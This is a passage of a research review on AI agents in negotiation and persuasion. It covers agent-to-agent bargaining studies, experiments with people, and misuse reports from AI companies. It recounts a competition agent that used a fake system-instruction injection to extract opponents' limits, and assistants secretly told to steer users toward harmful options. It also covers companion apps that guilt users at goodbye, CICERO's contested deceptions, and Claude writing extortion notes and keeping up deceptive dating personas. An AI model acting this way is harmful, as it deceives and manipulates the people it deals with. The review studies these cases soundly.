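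### Giving way to what the other side wants

The informed agents had taken note of their lists. Both models write out their reasoning before they reply, and the researchers used another language model to extract from this text what each agent believed about its opponent. By the middle of a negotiation, informed agents had correctly named roughly 70% or more of the priorities they were scored on. In one case, an informed buyer named the seller's three highest priorities (a high price, a sedan and annual service) before either side had made an offer.

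An informed agent could copy these priorities from its prompt, so its accuracy is poor evidence that it can infer them. Agents that weren't given the priorities also did better than chance, which is stronger evidence because they could use only the conversation.

Agents had difficulty turning this knowledge into offers. Suppose the seller has offered a sedan with a standard interior at $35,000, and its list shows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior. Switching to the luxury interior adds 0.15 to the buyer's score (before rescaling) and takes 0.03 off the seller's. Price has a weight of 0.17 for this buyer, about the average in the experiment, so each extra $1,000 lowers the buyer's score by 0.17/25, or about 0.007. For the seller, price has a weight of 0.30 over a $30,000 range, so each extra $1,000 raises its score by 0.01.

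| Seller's next offer | Change for the buyer | Change for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Luxury interior, $35,000 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Luxury interior, $41,000 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Luxury interior, $45,000 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

A seller exploiting its list would ask for $45,000, the most this buyer is allowed to pay, and the buyer would still prefer that offer to the old one. Sellers in the experiment mostly did the equivalent of adding the luxury interior and leaving the price at $35,000. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Average prices differed by less than $1,000 between sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior and sellers whose buyers conceded instead.

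Cosentino and colleagues also measured this turn by turn. Their measure of concession adds up how far a new offer moved towards what the agent believed the other side wanted:

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ)

Δ is the change in a term since the agent's previous offer, and d is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers. Own gain is the average movement in the agent's favour on its own top priorities:

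own gain = average of (s × Δ)

Here s is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent itself prefers. If the seller adds the luxury interior and leaves the price unchanged, the concession is 1 and the own gain is 0. If the same offer also raises the price to $41,000, the price moves by a fifth of the seller's range. The own gain is then 0.1, provided that price is one of the seller's two top priorities and the other doesn't change.

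When agents made a concession, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had a list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions. This measure would miss cases where an agent conceded and got something in return two turns later, but there is no sign in the final prices that sellers did this.

Qwen's sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while its buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. This may explain why giving the seller the list helped the buyer, since it showed an accommodating seller more to concede. With DeepSeek, buyers were accommodating too, and informing the buyer raised the seller's average slightly.

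When both Qwen agents had lists, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, and their deals came closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of contracts that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off. So the agents found more trades that suit both sides, like the home buyer's offer of an August closing for a lower price, but the informed side didn't reliably keep the gains.

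### Opening prices and forced trades

When a contract has many terms, a side that cares unusually strongly about price should get a better price and give way on other terms. In the 123 negotiations over sedans that Cosentino and colleagues analysed, the final price depended little on how much either side cared about it and much more on the first price anyone proposed.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, found that models similarly relied on fixed numbers when negotiating a house sale. The seller would take as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Earlier human negotiators had reached a median price of $230,000. When two copies of the same model bargained, the median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

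The researchers then varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it was under. With full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median stayed at $225,000 in all six scenarios, whichever side was desperate. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 even when the buyer had the advantage. These are all small models, so the results are weak evidence about the best ones, but they show that an agent can be told about a deadline in its prompt and still bargain as if there were none.

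Cosentino and colleagues tested whether the agents in the car sale knew what to trade but needed a push to do it. They made both agents fill in a template before each offer, naming something to concede, something to demand in return, and a package combining them. With the template, the failure rate among informed Qwen agents rose from 13% to 20%, and deals came no closer to the Pareto frontier.

Such trades can conflict. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller's next package offered accessories but returned the trade-in allowance to $5,000. Each offer was sensible on its own, but the seller's denied the buyer the higher allowance that the down payment was meant to secure.

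The researchers conclude that the agents cannot coordinate trades over many turns. That seems right about efficiency, but the experiment is a weaker test of whether the template helps an agent win, because both sides used it and any advantage would tend to cancel out.

### How far the car sale generalises

The same agents would probably do no better if they had to infer the other side's priorities, since they would get some wrong. But the lists also left out the facts most useful to someone buying a house. They ranked what the other side wanted without giving the reasons. The prompt included advice to offer just enough for the other side to accept, but not how much that was.

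A large weight on early delivery also imitates fear poorly, because an agent with that weight doesn't worry and so won't accept a bad offer just to stop worrying. The experiment therefore tests whether AI agents can exploit an opponent's priorities, but provides little evidence about whether they could exploit a person's fears.

The prompts may have made the agents too accommodating. The researchers told both sides that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth taking. Agents with stricter instructions might have demanded more in return for their concessions. But buyers and sellers got the same instructions, so the prompts can't explain why Qwen's sellers conceded more than its buyers did.

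The choice of model may be part of the explanation. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. Only the buyer was told whether its customers would want about 80 units of a product or about 40. The buyer and seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. When copies of the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. In games against another company's best model, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains as a seller.

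The sellers may thus have been easy to push partly because they were Qwen models. DeepSeek's sellers also gave things away in the car sale, so the problem isn't unique to Qwen, but two models are a small sample of AI agents.

Liang and Xu included newer and stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The top model from each company captured 98.9% of the available gains on average, before accounting for delay, compared with 91.0% for the weakest models. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, while the top models never did. These results suggest that stronger agents would waste less in the car sale. They don't show that a stronger agent would profit from knowing its opponent's priorities, because Liang and Xu never gave the seller the buyer's secret.

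In Liang and Xu's game, a well-chosen opening offer can in theory reveal to the seller whether the buyer expects high or low demand. A buyer expecting high demand accepts the offer, and one expecting low demand refuses and makes a counter-offer, so the two sides agree within two rounds. The AI agents took about three rounds on average, and the best models took more rounds than the weakest. Liang and Xu describe the agents' bargaining as a search by proposal and rejection.

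Letting the agents talk also affected the price, but which side gained depended on the model. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, while results for Google's two stronger models shifted in the seller's favour.

### Warm, ruthless and well-prepared agents

Most people who deploy an agent can't retrain the model, but they can tell it how to behave. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people wrote instructions for agents in an international competition. The agents bargained with one another 180,098 times, over a rental contract, a job contract and the price of furniture. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests).

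Warm agents got better results for themselves across all negotiations, mainly because they reached more agreements. But when negotiations over rental and job contracts ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. As a hypothetical example, if failed negotiations earn zero points, an agent that reaches a deal in 80% of negotiations and earns 50 points per deal averages 40 points per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 60% and earns 60 points per deal averages 36.

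The competition did not assign warmth at random, and someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a better one in other ways. Vaccaro and Curhan propose experiments that would avoid this problem by setting each agent's warmth and dominance directly, then pairing every combination with every other. These experiments could show whether a dominant agent does best against a submissive opponent, as theories of personality suggest. Their article reports no results.

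MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one agent in the competition, "Therapist 2.0", whose author told it to act as a therapist and build rapport, then use everything it learned by listening to get as much as it could. It did well at reaching deals and at claiming value for itself, and its opponents rated the experience highly. By contrast, other agents often walked away from "The Art of the Deal", whose author had told it to use ruthless tactics.

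Therapist 2.0 is a single agent, and its success doesn't show that listening to the other side helped. It might have done as well by being pleasant and bargaining hard, without using anything it learned. To test this, the competition would have needed a second version with the same manner but no instruction to exploit what it heard.

The agent "Inject+Voss" is a better example of the value of knowledge, though it obtained its opponents' limits by deception. It sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking it to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. In an earlier draft of the paper by Vaccaro and colleagues, it ranked first for claiming value and in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction.

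This fits the pricing model, in which knowing someone's exact limit is worth far more than a hint about it. The agents in the car sale had a ranked list of wishes and still had to work out what to charge for each, whereas Inject+Voss could hold out for a specific number. Its author also told it to keep asking, "How am I supposed to do that?", so some of its success may have come from that pressure. The injection trick exploits a weakness in how language models follow instructions, so it provides little evidence of how well AI can read people.

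Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its goals, how much each term was worth, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted. It kept this plan from its opponents. In the earlier draft, the agent with the best combined results used this kind of preparation. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value. Studying the other side was only one part of the preparation, and the competition can't show how much it contributed.

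In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo agents personalities that were high or low on one of the Big Five traits. When the agents had to divide $100, disagreeable agents got an average of $67 against agreeable ones if they made the first offer and $59 if their opponent did. These averages cover only games that ended in a deal. Disagreeable agents often failed to reach one, and they never reached one with each other.

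Noh and Chang set each agent's personality traits in its own prompt, and they do not describe telling it anything about its opponent's personality. The disagreeable agents were stubborn with everybody, and agreeable opponents gave in. Noh and Chang conclude that an agent can be made to exploit agreeable opponents, but an agent that used psychological targeting would first judge who was agreeable, then be stubborn only with them.

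The advantage also mostly disappeared when the agents divided three kinds of goods that they valued differently, because each could give up what it valued least. Even then, an agent with the advantage couldn't be sure of a deal. Of the 130 games that reached the last round, 64 ended in a refusal, although refusing left both sides with nothing.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold real possessions on behalf of Anthropic employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without checking with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard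 and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals nobody carried out. In two of the four versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of being Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are substantial because half of all items sold for $12 or less. In the two mixed markets, people represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. As Anthropic acknowledges, the price estimates are weaker because the agents chose which deals to pursue. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the figures may overstate how much better it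 haggled.

The employees didn't seem to notice, rating Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance could explain that split, though with so few people, only a strong preference would have been distinguishable from chance.

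The experiment gives no direct evidence that Opus won by reading its opponents better. Claude had interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the answers went into their own agent's instructions. Each agent therefore started with information about the person it represented and had to learn about the other side from the listings and the haggling. Opus and Haiku received the same kind of information, so the price gap measures how much a more capable model helps.

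In some of Anthropic's examples, the more capable model may have got a higher price just by asking for one, which requires no insight into the particular buyer. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. As in the car sale, the final price followed the opening one. A more capable model may also be better at sensing what an opponent will pay, and Anthropic's data can't rule that out.

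Telling the agents to bargain aggressively made little difference. Sellers who had asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less. Anthropic notes that this is hard to reconcile with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompts affect how well their agents perform.

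Both models came from the same company, which limits what the result shows about capability. In the supply-contract games, Liang and Xu also found that the stronger of two OpenAI models took the larger share. Between companies, a model's maker was a better predictor of its gains than its capability was, and Qwen3-Max, a strong model, did worst as a seller. Paying for a better agent may therefore not help if the other side uses a model from a different company.

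In Project Deal, one agent also guessed its client's taste perfectly but used the guess poorly. It bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and he didn't need a second.

Anthropic could test whether knowing the other side helps an agent bargain by running the market again with Opus on both sides and secretly giving half of the agents the other person's interview. Those interviews covered what people hoped to buy and the lowest prices they would accept. If the informed agents earned more for the same items, the difference would come from what they knew about the other person.

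## Experiments in which AI bargains with people

Results from bargaining between AI agents may not carry over to people, who can take offence at a low offer, feel bound by a promise or get angry at a threat. In experiments where AI has bargained with people, the stakes have ranged from a few minutes of a person's time to an overdue debt.

### Dividing 100 points with GPT-5.4

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people at the University of Osaka play ten games each, either against each other or against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In each game, the first player proposes how to divide 100 points. If the second player refuses, they make a counter-offer, and if the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final offer. After a third refusal, both get nothing. Each refusal reduces the value of the points to 60% of their previous value for the first player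 and 40% for the second. The researchers paid each person for one randomly chosen game, at 40 yen a point.

If both players cared only about money, the first would offer 16 points and the second would accept. In the final stage, the first player could demand all 100 points. Those points lose 40% of their value to the first player during the wait, so at the second stage the first player would accept 60. The second player could then keep 40, which are worth only 16 points to the second player at the start of the game.

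Almost nobody offered that little. A third of the participants played against other people. Another third played against GPT-5.4, and nobody received the AI's points. The rest also played against GPT-5.4, but under a rule that could turn an AI's points into a participant's pay.

| Opponent | People's average opening offer | Even splits people offered | Offers below 50 that people accepted | Games without a deal |
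|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 of 130 | 85% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4, points go to nobody | 38.2 | 9 of 130 | 86% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4, points may go to a person | 38.3 | 11 of 130 | 98% | 0% |

People offered an AI about 3.5 points less than they offered a person. They were no more willing to refuse an unequal offer from an AI than from a person, and in the last five games they were less willing. They also reported less anger and disappointment when an AI made the offers.

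Participants' beliefs about what others would offer explain little of this. Before playing, they predicted what people and the AI would offer, and these predictions did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who overestimated other people's generosity made higher offers and refused more unequal ones, but the main differences remained after accounting for this. Fu and colleagues think that people care less about fairness when dealing with a machine, and that a strong first player has little reason to act on that concern.

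However, the questionnaire did not ask which offers people expected the other side to refuse, and those expectations may have affected what they offered. The researchers separately had GPT-5.4 respond to every possible opening offer 100 times. It accepted 30 points 62% of the time and 38 points 98% of the time. When it refused, it usually proposed giving the first player 60 points, which by then were worth 36. On average, the first player therefore earns about 57 points by offering the AI 30, about 61 by offering 38, and 50 by offering an even split. People's average offer to the AI was close to the most profitable one. They may have offered each other more out of kindness, or to avoid an angry refusal.

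An AI that bargains for a home buyer resembles the third group's opponent, because a person receives what it gains. People in that group accepted nearly every offer, perhaps because refusing could have cost a fellow participant money. But a seller may feel less protective of a buyer who uses AI to negotiate a lower price.

GPT-5.4's only information about its opponents was their moves in the current game, and 253 of its 260 opening offers were exactly 40 points. The experiment therefore shows how people treat an AI that makes no attempt to read them. Other studies that Fu and colleagues review give mixed results. In one, people rejected unfavorable offers from an AI more often than the same offers from a person. In another, participants adjusted their counter-offers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they thought the algorithm was better informed.

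### Calls about overdue debts

People who miss a loan payment have reason to fear consequences such as a damaged credit record or a call to their parents. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers to collect overdue payments between 2021 and 2023.

The AI spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise as a machine's. It stated the debt, usually asked for payment within two hours, and sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven categories, each with scripted replies. If a borrower was short of money, it might suggest borrowing from family. It warned of late fees, more calls and trouble borrowing in future, and sometimes mentioned the "emergency contacts" the borrower had listed, typically parents and colleagues. The AI chose its replies based on what the borrower said and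 did not tailor them to a profile of the borrower.

Each month the company randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by people who were late for the second time. AI called half of these borrowers for the first four days of collection before humans took over, and humans called the other half throughout. After one day, AI had collected about a third less than humans. By the end of its four days, the gap was 12% of the overdue amount. It shrank to 2% within five days of the handover, but a year later it was still 0.7%. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 payments.

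Humans made 29% more calls on the first day, which explains some of the gap. But even in the first call that a borrower answered, AI was 21 percentage points less likely to get a promise to pay. Among borrowers who promised to pay, those who promised a human were 20 percentage points more likely to pay that same day. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, an AI that correctly identifies what someone fears could still be worse than a human at getting them to act on that fear.

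A change in the company's calls to borrowers' emergency contacts, who are family and colleagues, offers a rough test of social pressure. Until April 2022, human callers rang these contacts much more often than AI did by the third day of collection. The company then stopped all such calls in the first days of collection, and AI's shortfall on the third day fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that calling these contacts is a powerful tactic. But the comparison is between two periods, and the company had also improved its AI in late 2021, which probably accounts for some of the change.

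The study shows that borrowers repaid more when a person, rather than an AI, gave them much the same warnings. It also doesn't show how much the warnings themselves achieved, because AI and human callers both gave them and no group of borrowers received calls without them.

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports a very different result from two field experiments with a loan collection firm. AI callers collected 49% to 94% more than human employees when the firm told callers to be pleasant to borrowers who were slightly late and stern with those who were repeatedly late. When the instructions did not suit the borrower, AI did worse than the employees because it followed the instructions more faithfully.

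These borrowers did not know they were talking to an AI, which may explain much of the contrast. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient salespeople, but made 80% fewer sales if they began by saying they were machines. The result with these borrowers also suggests that even a crude fact about a person, such as how often they pay late, can be useful. But the 49% to 94% advantage is over human callers, not over an AI that used the same tone with everyone, so it doesn't measure how much fitting the tone to the borrower helped.

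### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested assistants that concealed their purpose. The researchers asked 233 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation came with four options, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

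One version of the assistant was told to help the user. Another was secretly told to steer the user toward a particular harmful option, for which it would earn 100 points. It would earn 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics to use, including charm, guilt, urgency and made-up information.

All three assistants also had the participant's scores on a ten-item personality questionnaire. The two manipulative assistants had instructions to work out what the participant believed, wanted and felt, and to consider the weaknesses associated with the participant's personality.

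In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases when the assistant had only the secret target, 60% when it also had the list of tactics, and 28% with the helpful assistant (the paper's abstract gives 36%). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%. The list of tactics added nothing measurable to these rates, and the assistant that had it seldom tried to frighten anyone. It mostly used charm and what the researchers call pleasure induction. It used urgency in 3% of its replies about shopping and guilt in 5% of those about emotional problems.

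Most participants did not notice the manipulation. In the shopping scenarios, 87% found the assistant with only a secret target helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. For the assistant that also had tactics, the figures were 79% and 29%, so the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice.

The experiment is good evidence that a dishonest adviser can mislead people when they know little about the options. The products were made up and unbranded, so participants couldn't look them up or draw on experience. Participants also spent no money, and the budgets and problems belonged to an imaginary user. People spending their own savings might check more carefully, or they might be easier to push because they are worried.

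The experiment by Sabour and colleagues can't show whether the personality scores helped, because every assistant received them. The experiment also had no group that decided without an assistant, so the difference in results between the helpful and manipulative assistants combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner to talk to, earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37% of the goodbyes on average, ranging from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. For example, companions claimed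 to need the user or complained that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish that is run by a public benefit company, never replied manipulatively.

The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six prepared answers. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

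| Jessie's answer to the farewell | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says she exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 |
| Complains that they are leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Protests that she never got an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Has one more thing to say first | 98 | 3.6 |

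De Freitas and colleagues classify the most effective answer as an appeal to the fear of missing out, but it seems to have worked by making people curious. Everyone in a sample of people who replied to it showed interest in what Jessie had to say. Participants' ratings of their own guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, even after the answer designed to make them feel guilty. Anger helped to explain the extra messages, since some people stayed to tell Jessie off. Three quarters of those who replied to any of the manipulative answers repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

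Part of the effect may have nothing to do with emotion. The calm farewell ends the conversation, while the others give the user something to respond to. For example, a person has to write at least once more to hear Jessie's "one more thing". A neutral question, such as what the user was having for dinner, would have been a useful comparison. The stakes were also low, because the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye and probably few of them needed to leave.

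Everyone in a group received the same sentence, so the experiment measures how well generic lines work. A companion that has talked to someone for months could mention the loneliness they have described, and guilt might work better in a friendship that long. But in the final experiment, the tactics that kept people talking also made them more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling.

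### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

CICERO, the best-known AI negotiator to face people, predates these chatbots. Meta's researchers published it in *Science* in 2022. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn, the players make private deals, which they are free to break, and then all reveal their moves at once.

CICERO began each turn by predicting every player's move from the board and the conversations so far. Its predictions drew on records of human games, because people do not play as a purely calculating opponent would. It then searched for a good move given what the others would probably do, and used that search to revise its predictions. This produced two intended moves, one for itself and one for the player it was writing to. A language model wrote a message consistent with both moves, and filters removed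 messages that made no sense or would have damaged CICERO's position.

In 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It predicted what the other players would do next, without using personality profiles.

CICERO's messages may have contributed less to its wins than its planning did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports about two dozen further games in which CICERO consistently beat people through strategy but remained weak at persuading and deceiving them.

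Researchers disagreed about whether CICERO deceived the other players. Meta said it had trained CICERO to be largely honest, because each message had to match the moves it was planning when it wrote. In *AI Deception*, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this with examples from Meta's own games. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to attack through the North Sea, then told England it would help defend those waters, and finally told Germany that England believed it.

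Some of CICERO's betrayals may have happened because it made a promise that matched its plans and then changed those plans. That explanation doesn't fit the North Sea case well, because the deal with Germany came before the assurance to England. Lying is a normal part of Diplomacy, so the example is more a reason to doubt Meta's description of the program than to criticize how it played.

### The missing experiment

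None of these studies compares the same AI negotiator with and without an inferred psychological profile of its human opponent. No such experiment seems to have been published by October 2026.

The experiment closest to this report's subject is probably the one in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026). Sixty-six people each negotiated twice with a humanoid robot that watched their faces and adjusted its demands to their expressions. In one session, the robot used a standard program for reading faces. In the other, it used one that had trained on that person's face beforehand and kept learning during the session, to help it avoid errors such as mistaking concentration for anger.

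With the personalised program, the robot got better deals for itself and people made larger concessions, though their own results did not change significantly. This suggests that adapting to a person can help a negotiator. However, the personalised program's readings of emotional arousal were also higher on average and covered a wider range. Since the robot changed its demands when the readings changed, it may have gained by reacting more strongly rather than by reading people more accurately. A program trained on somebody else's face would have been a good control. Reading a momentary expression is also different from reading a trait or a fear about a particular date.

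Researchers could test how much a profile helps an AI bargain by having each participant have a friendly chat with an AI interviewer, then sell something they own to a separate AI buyer. The interviewer would write a profile of what it inferred about each person's traits, deadline, hopes and worries. The researchers would then randomly give the buyer that person's profile, someone else's profile or none. The buyer's model, instructions and spending limit would be the same in all three groups.

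The group without a profile would be the baseline, and the group with a stranger's profile would show whether having any profile, accurate or not, changes how the buyer bargains. Researchers could test inference, use and effect separately by checking the inferences against what sellers had privately told them, comparing the buyer's offers between groups, and comparing the prices. They would have to count failed sales as zero gain.

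Such an experiment needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, when results vary with a standard deviation of s, each group needs about

n = 16 × (s/d)²

Suppose the buyer gains $5 per negotiation on average, with a standard deviation of $2.50. Detecting a 50-cent advantage takes about 400 people per group. If a profile adds only 5%, as personal data did in the largest study of political conversations, the advantage is 25 cents and each group needs about 1,600 people.

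Vaccaro and Curhan propose having an agent negotiate in the same manner with people and with other AIs, to see whether warmth earns the same trust from both. Adding that comparison would show whether the cheaper experiments between AI agents predict how a profile affects people. These experiments would not reproduce the dread of paying for two homes, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't let researchers create it. Researchers could instead recruit people who already have a deadline, such as tenants selling furniture before they move, and guarantee each a fair minimum price afterwards.

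## Recorded use in extortion, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns

Some criminals and security services have used AI to frighten people deliberately, which an ethics committee would not let researchers do. AI companies publish reports on the users they catch. The companies can see users' requests and the model's answers, so their reports are good evidence of what users tried to do and what the AI did for them. The reports are much weaker evidence of how victims reacted, which the companies mostly cannot see.

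The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, that it picked its most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so counting them can't show how common such misuse is. A company writing about its own product may also want to look vigilant, and outsiders can't check most of the conversations. Anthropic admits several failures of its safeguards, which makes its account more believable.

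None of these cases has a comparison group. Suppose a gang sends each of 17 victims a ransom note tailored to that victim, and eight pay. If 30% of victims pay after an ordinary note, about five of the 17 would have paid anyway, and there is about a one in ten chance that eight or more would have paid even with ordinary notes. In practice, the companies rarely even know how many victims paid.

### Ransom demands based on stolen accounts

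In 2025, a criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 broke into organisations' networks, stole their data and threatened to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

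Claude helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen files, used each organisation's financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The notes cited exact financial figures, the number of employees and the penalties that regulators in the victim's industry could impose. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that listed other ways to make money from the data. Anthropic published a reconstructed sample plan, in which one option was to blackmail an organisation's biggest donors individually.

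Anthropic calls the demands "psychologically targeted". They addressed what each victim had most reason to fear, but Anthropic describes no attempt to work out any executive's personality or private worries. Anyone running a hospital would fear a fine for leaked patient records. The criminal profiled an organisation, using accounts and contracts.

Such a profile can still be worth a lot. Suppose that publication would cost a hospital an amount D. If the hospital thinks the criminal will publish with probability r after a refusal and s after a payment, the most it should pay is

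(r − s) × D

If D is $1 million, r is 90% and s is 40%, the limit is $500,000. Stolen financial records help the criminal estimate D and see how much cash the hospital has. In terms of the pricing model, this is closer to knowing exactly what the ticket is worth to the buyer than to having a rough label for her. But knowing the hospital's finances doesn't make the criminal's promise to delete the data more believable. If the hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that he will publish even after being paid, its limit falls to $200,000.

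His threat to publish is more credible than the home buyer's threat to walk away, because carrying it out would cost him almost nothing.

Anthropic does not say whether any organisation paid or whether the criminal contacted any donors. Even if some organisations paid, a standard note might have worked just as well.

The same report describes a hacker who came closer to profiling individuals. Using data stolen from people's computers, he had Claude sort the websites each person visited into categories and rank the person's interests by how often they visited. Anthropic says this helped to decide which victims to pursue, but does not describe any messages written to fit the profiles.

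### Dating apps and romance scams

A Chinese app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 personas on the apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages. That averages at most 94 messages per person, or about seven a day. Users had a message allowance and bought more messages with in-app coins, so the studio earned more the longer they kept talking.

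About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make the apps look authentic. These workers could appear on video calls, which Claude could not do.

The studio seems to have relied more on a fixed script than on individual profiles. It told Claude never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take every user through the same conversational stages in the same order. Its software did track whether each user had begun to suspect a bot, but Anthropic describes no stored record of each person's hopes or fears and no separate scripts for different kinds of people.

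Although the sequence of stages was fixed, Claude could respond to whatever a lonely user had just written, so most of the personalisation probably came from the conversation. This fits the political experiments, in which profiles added little to a conversation.

Some users told the personas about a serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a conversation revealed that the studio was deceiving people for money.

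Thousands of people evidently kept talking to the personas, but Anthropic gives no figures for what they spent. It also can't say how many would have left if the personas had responded less closely to their messages.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that aimed advertisements for a fake dating agency at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a receptionist then asked each man to choose from a menu of types of women and relationships, so the scammers learned what he hoped for without having to infer it.

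Human scammers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks", such as putting down a hotel deposit. ChatGPT also wrote daily reports that listed a "kill" value for each victim. This was the scammers' own estimate of the largest final payment he would make. OpenAI does not say how they calculated it or how often they were right.

The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded. If so, the scam depended heavily on finding susceptible men.

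Another group in OpenAI's report posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to earlier scams. Such victims hope to get their money back, so the group could appeal to a strong hope without knowing anything else about them. The group used ChatGPT mostly for translation. The FBI has warned that this scam exploits the emotional state of victims, particularly elderly ones.

Scammers seem to believe that emotional skill sells. In 2025, Anthropic found a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users that wrote romance-scam messages and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model" (EQ refers to emotional intelligence). The advertisement is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the bot's messages worked better than those scammers wrote themselves.

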